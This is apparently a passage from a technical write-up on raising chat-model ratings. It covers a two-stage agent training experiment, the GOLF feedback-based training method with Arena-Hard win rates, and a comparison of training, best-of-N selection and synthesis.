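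In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come last, with a median answer of 61 tokens. After the second stage, its median answer was 508 tokens, and its style-adjusted rating had risen from 207 points below NVIDIA's chat model to 35 below. With style held equal, that would raise its expected share of votes against NVIDIA's model from 23% to 45%. It improved only slightly on the capability benchmarks. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so longer answers weren't the only way to improve.

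### Does chat resist extra computation?

Training can change chat scores a great deal, so chat can still benefit from extra computation. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses aggregation to train a chat model. In its method, GOLF, the model attempts a prompt several times and a judge criticises each attempt. The model then reads its failed attempts with the criticisms and writes improved versions. When every original attempt fails, one successful revision replaces a failed attempt as a training example. Once trained, the model gives a single reply as usual.

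| Model | Before training | Ordinary preference training | GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.6% | 13.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9% | 50.1% | 52.0% |

These are win rates on Arena-Hard v2 with GPT-4o as the judge and no style control, so style may account for some of the gains. Combining attempts during training helped Llama much more than Qwen, which gained most of its 18 points from ordinary preference training. In the earlier experiments, synthesis and repair at reply time changed Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard score by only −1.0 and +3.2 points, though the settings differed.

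Longer reasoning at reply time seems to help chat about as much as aggregation does. Both have usually changed scores by less than ten points, though reasoning tends to help more on hard prompts. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that chat's small gains are specific to aggregation.

Training has more room than selection to improve chat because it can change what the model normally writes, including its style. GRPO compares eight replies to a prompt, much as best-of-eight does, but it uses the comparison to adjust the model and repeats this on thousands of prompts. Best-of-N can only choose from the replies the current model writes. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer rose from 61 tokens to 508. A selector could have favoured longer answers, but it could have matched that rise only if most pools already contained an answer that long. Synthesis can make such a change without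 training, which may be one reason it often gains more than selection on judged chat.
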